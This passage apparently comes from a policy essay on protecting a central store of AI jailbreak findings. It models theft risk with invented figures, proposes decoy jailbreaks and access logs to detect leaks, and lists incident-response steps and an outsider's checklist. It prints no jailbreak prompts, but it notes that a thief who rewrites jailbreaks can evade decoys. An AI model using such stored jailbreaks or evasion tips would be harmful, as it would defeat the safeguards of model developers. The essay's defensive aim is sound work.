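| Central index added | 20 findings, plus a 5% chance of losing the index | 40 findings, or 400 index entries without methods |
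| Central copies kept | 40 findings | 400 findings |
| Central copies deleted after 60 days | About 23 findings | About 66 findings |

The last row assumes that the thief copies the store once and leaves. An intruder who stayed for 90 days would also see the 99 or so findings that arrived in that time, about 164 in total. Mozilla's intruder had access for at least a year, and someone with access to this store for that long would see more than 400. Deletion therefore gives much less protection if nobody notices the intruder. Deletion also has to cover backups, where Schulte found the CIA's archives.

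#### Whether sharing prevents more harm than it adds

The benefit of a central store is that other developers can fix shared flaws sooner. Suppose 40 of the 400 findings also work on other developers' models, and sharing gets them fixed there 120 days earlier. If attackers have a 20% chance per year of finding any given one without help, their chance of finding it in those 120 days is 1 − 0.8^(120/365), or about 7%. Sharing would therefore keep attackers from finding about 2.8 working jailbreaks a year.

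On these invented figures, a central store that kept everything would add 20 expected losses and prevent fewer than three. Deleting entries after 60 days would cut the added losses to 3.3, roughly the number prevented. The store would prevent more losses than it added if more than about 47 of the 400 findings were shared, or if attackers were better at finding jailbreaks on their own.

A better design is to send the centre only the 40 shared findings. It would hold about seven at a time and add 0.3 to the expected loss. The affected developers would need copies too. If three developers kept a copy of each finding for 30 days, those copies would add another 0.5. The total added loss of 0.8 is well below the 2.8 jailbreaks that sharing keeps from attackers.

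This favours an index of all findings, with a temporary central copy of the few that affect several developers. The finder or the clearinghouse's testers can often identify those few by trying the jailbreak on other public models.

Counting findings equally is crude, because one universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 might be worth more to a thief than everything a store holds on Grok. The operator may therefore want to keep the most serious entries for days instead of weeks. This calculation assigns no benefit to sharing harmful answers, since having the answer doesn't help another developer block the request any sooner.

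Deleting the central copy also shouldn't excuse a developer from fixing the jailbreak promptly. The index entry should stay open until the developer confirms a fix, and someone should test the jailbreak on each new model. The developer can keep its own copy for these tests.

### How to notice copying

The CIA didn't know its hacking tools had been stolen until WikiLeaks revealed it. A store of AI findings can detect a theft sooner by keeping a log that its own administrators can't change and raising an alarm when anyone opens far more entries than their work requires. Watermarked copies may also help trace a leak.

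False entries can reveal the theft of a bug database. They should work especially well in a store of jailbreaks, because anyone who uses a jailbreak on a hosted model has to send it to the model's developer. The operator could plant decoy jailbreaks that don't work and ask developers to watch for prompts that contain the decoys' wording.

Suppose a store holds 66 real entries and ten decoys, and a thief picks five to try. The chance that at least one is a decoy is about 52%. With 20 decoys, it rises to 74%. A thief who rewrote the jailbreaks before trying them would still escape notice. The operator would also have to tell honest testers which entries to ignore, and any tester could pass that list on.

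Monitoring requests for the store's real entries can also help detect a leak. If an outsider uses a jailbreak recorded only in the store, they may have discovered it independently, but two or three such cases in a week would be hard to explain that way.

The operator should also publish a contact address for reporting suspected leaks. Outsiders raised the alarm in the CIA, HackerOne and Trenchant cases. A researcher who is offered a jailbreak for sale and recognizes it may be the first to know of a theft.

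### What to prepare before a theft

The CIA had no response packages ready for the day its tools became public. In an AI store, the package for each jailbreak could include a tested way of blocking it, even one too disruptive for everyday use, and the names of people to call at each affected developer. It should also rate how severe the jailbreak is while secret and how severe it would be if public, so that staff know which jailbreaks to handle first.

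A developer might have to take a model offline, or block hundreds of harmless requests for every dangerous one while it works on a better fix. Someone should have the authority to order either step at any hour. The operator and the government should also agree in advance on what evidence officials would need before ordering a suspension, because Anthropic and the US government were still arguing about a single jailbreak after Fable 5 went offline.

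The EU platform shows how hard it is to plan for an outage or breach of the reporting system. ENISA tells manufacturers to wait if the platform goes down. In an emergency they may contact their national team directly, but they must still file the report on the platform afterwards. After a breach, ENISA has to inform the network of national teams and the Commission, and the teams can stop passing reports through the platform. ENISA's description of this duty doesn't mention telling the manufacturers whose product flaws were on the platform.

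The operator of an AI store should promise to tell the developers about a theft within hours, because they are the ones who can block the jailbreaks. The operator also needs a way to reach them that doesn't depend on the compromised system. It should set a deadline for announcing a theft publicly before one happens, because a few months of reasonable silence can easily turn into years, as it did with Microsoft's bug database.

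The operator could test most of this by staging a theft of dummy entries and timing how long staff take to notice it, list what was taken and reach every developer.

### A checklist for outsiders

An outsider can judge a store without seeing a single jailbreak by asking its operator these questions:

1. How many entries have no fix, and how old is the oldest?
2. Does the store contain any harmful answers, and who needs them?
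3. How many people can read the full wording of a typical entry, and can any one of them copy the whole collection?
4. When does the operator delete an entry, and does that include backups and recipients' copies?
5. If someone's account were compromised today, could the operator list everything it had opened in the past year?
6. How long did staff take to notice the last practice theft?
7. Can the operator cut off any recipient, including a government agency or a company that funds it?
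8. After a real theft, who would hear within a day, and when would the public hear?
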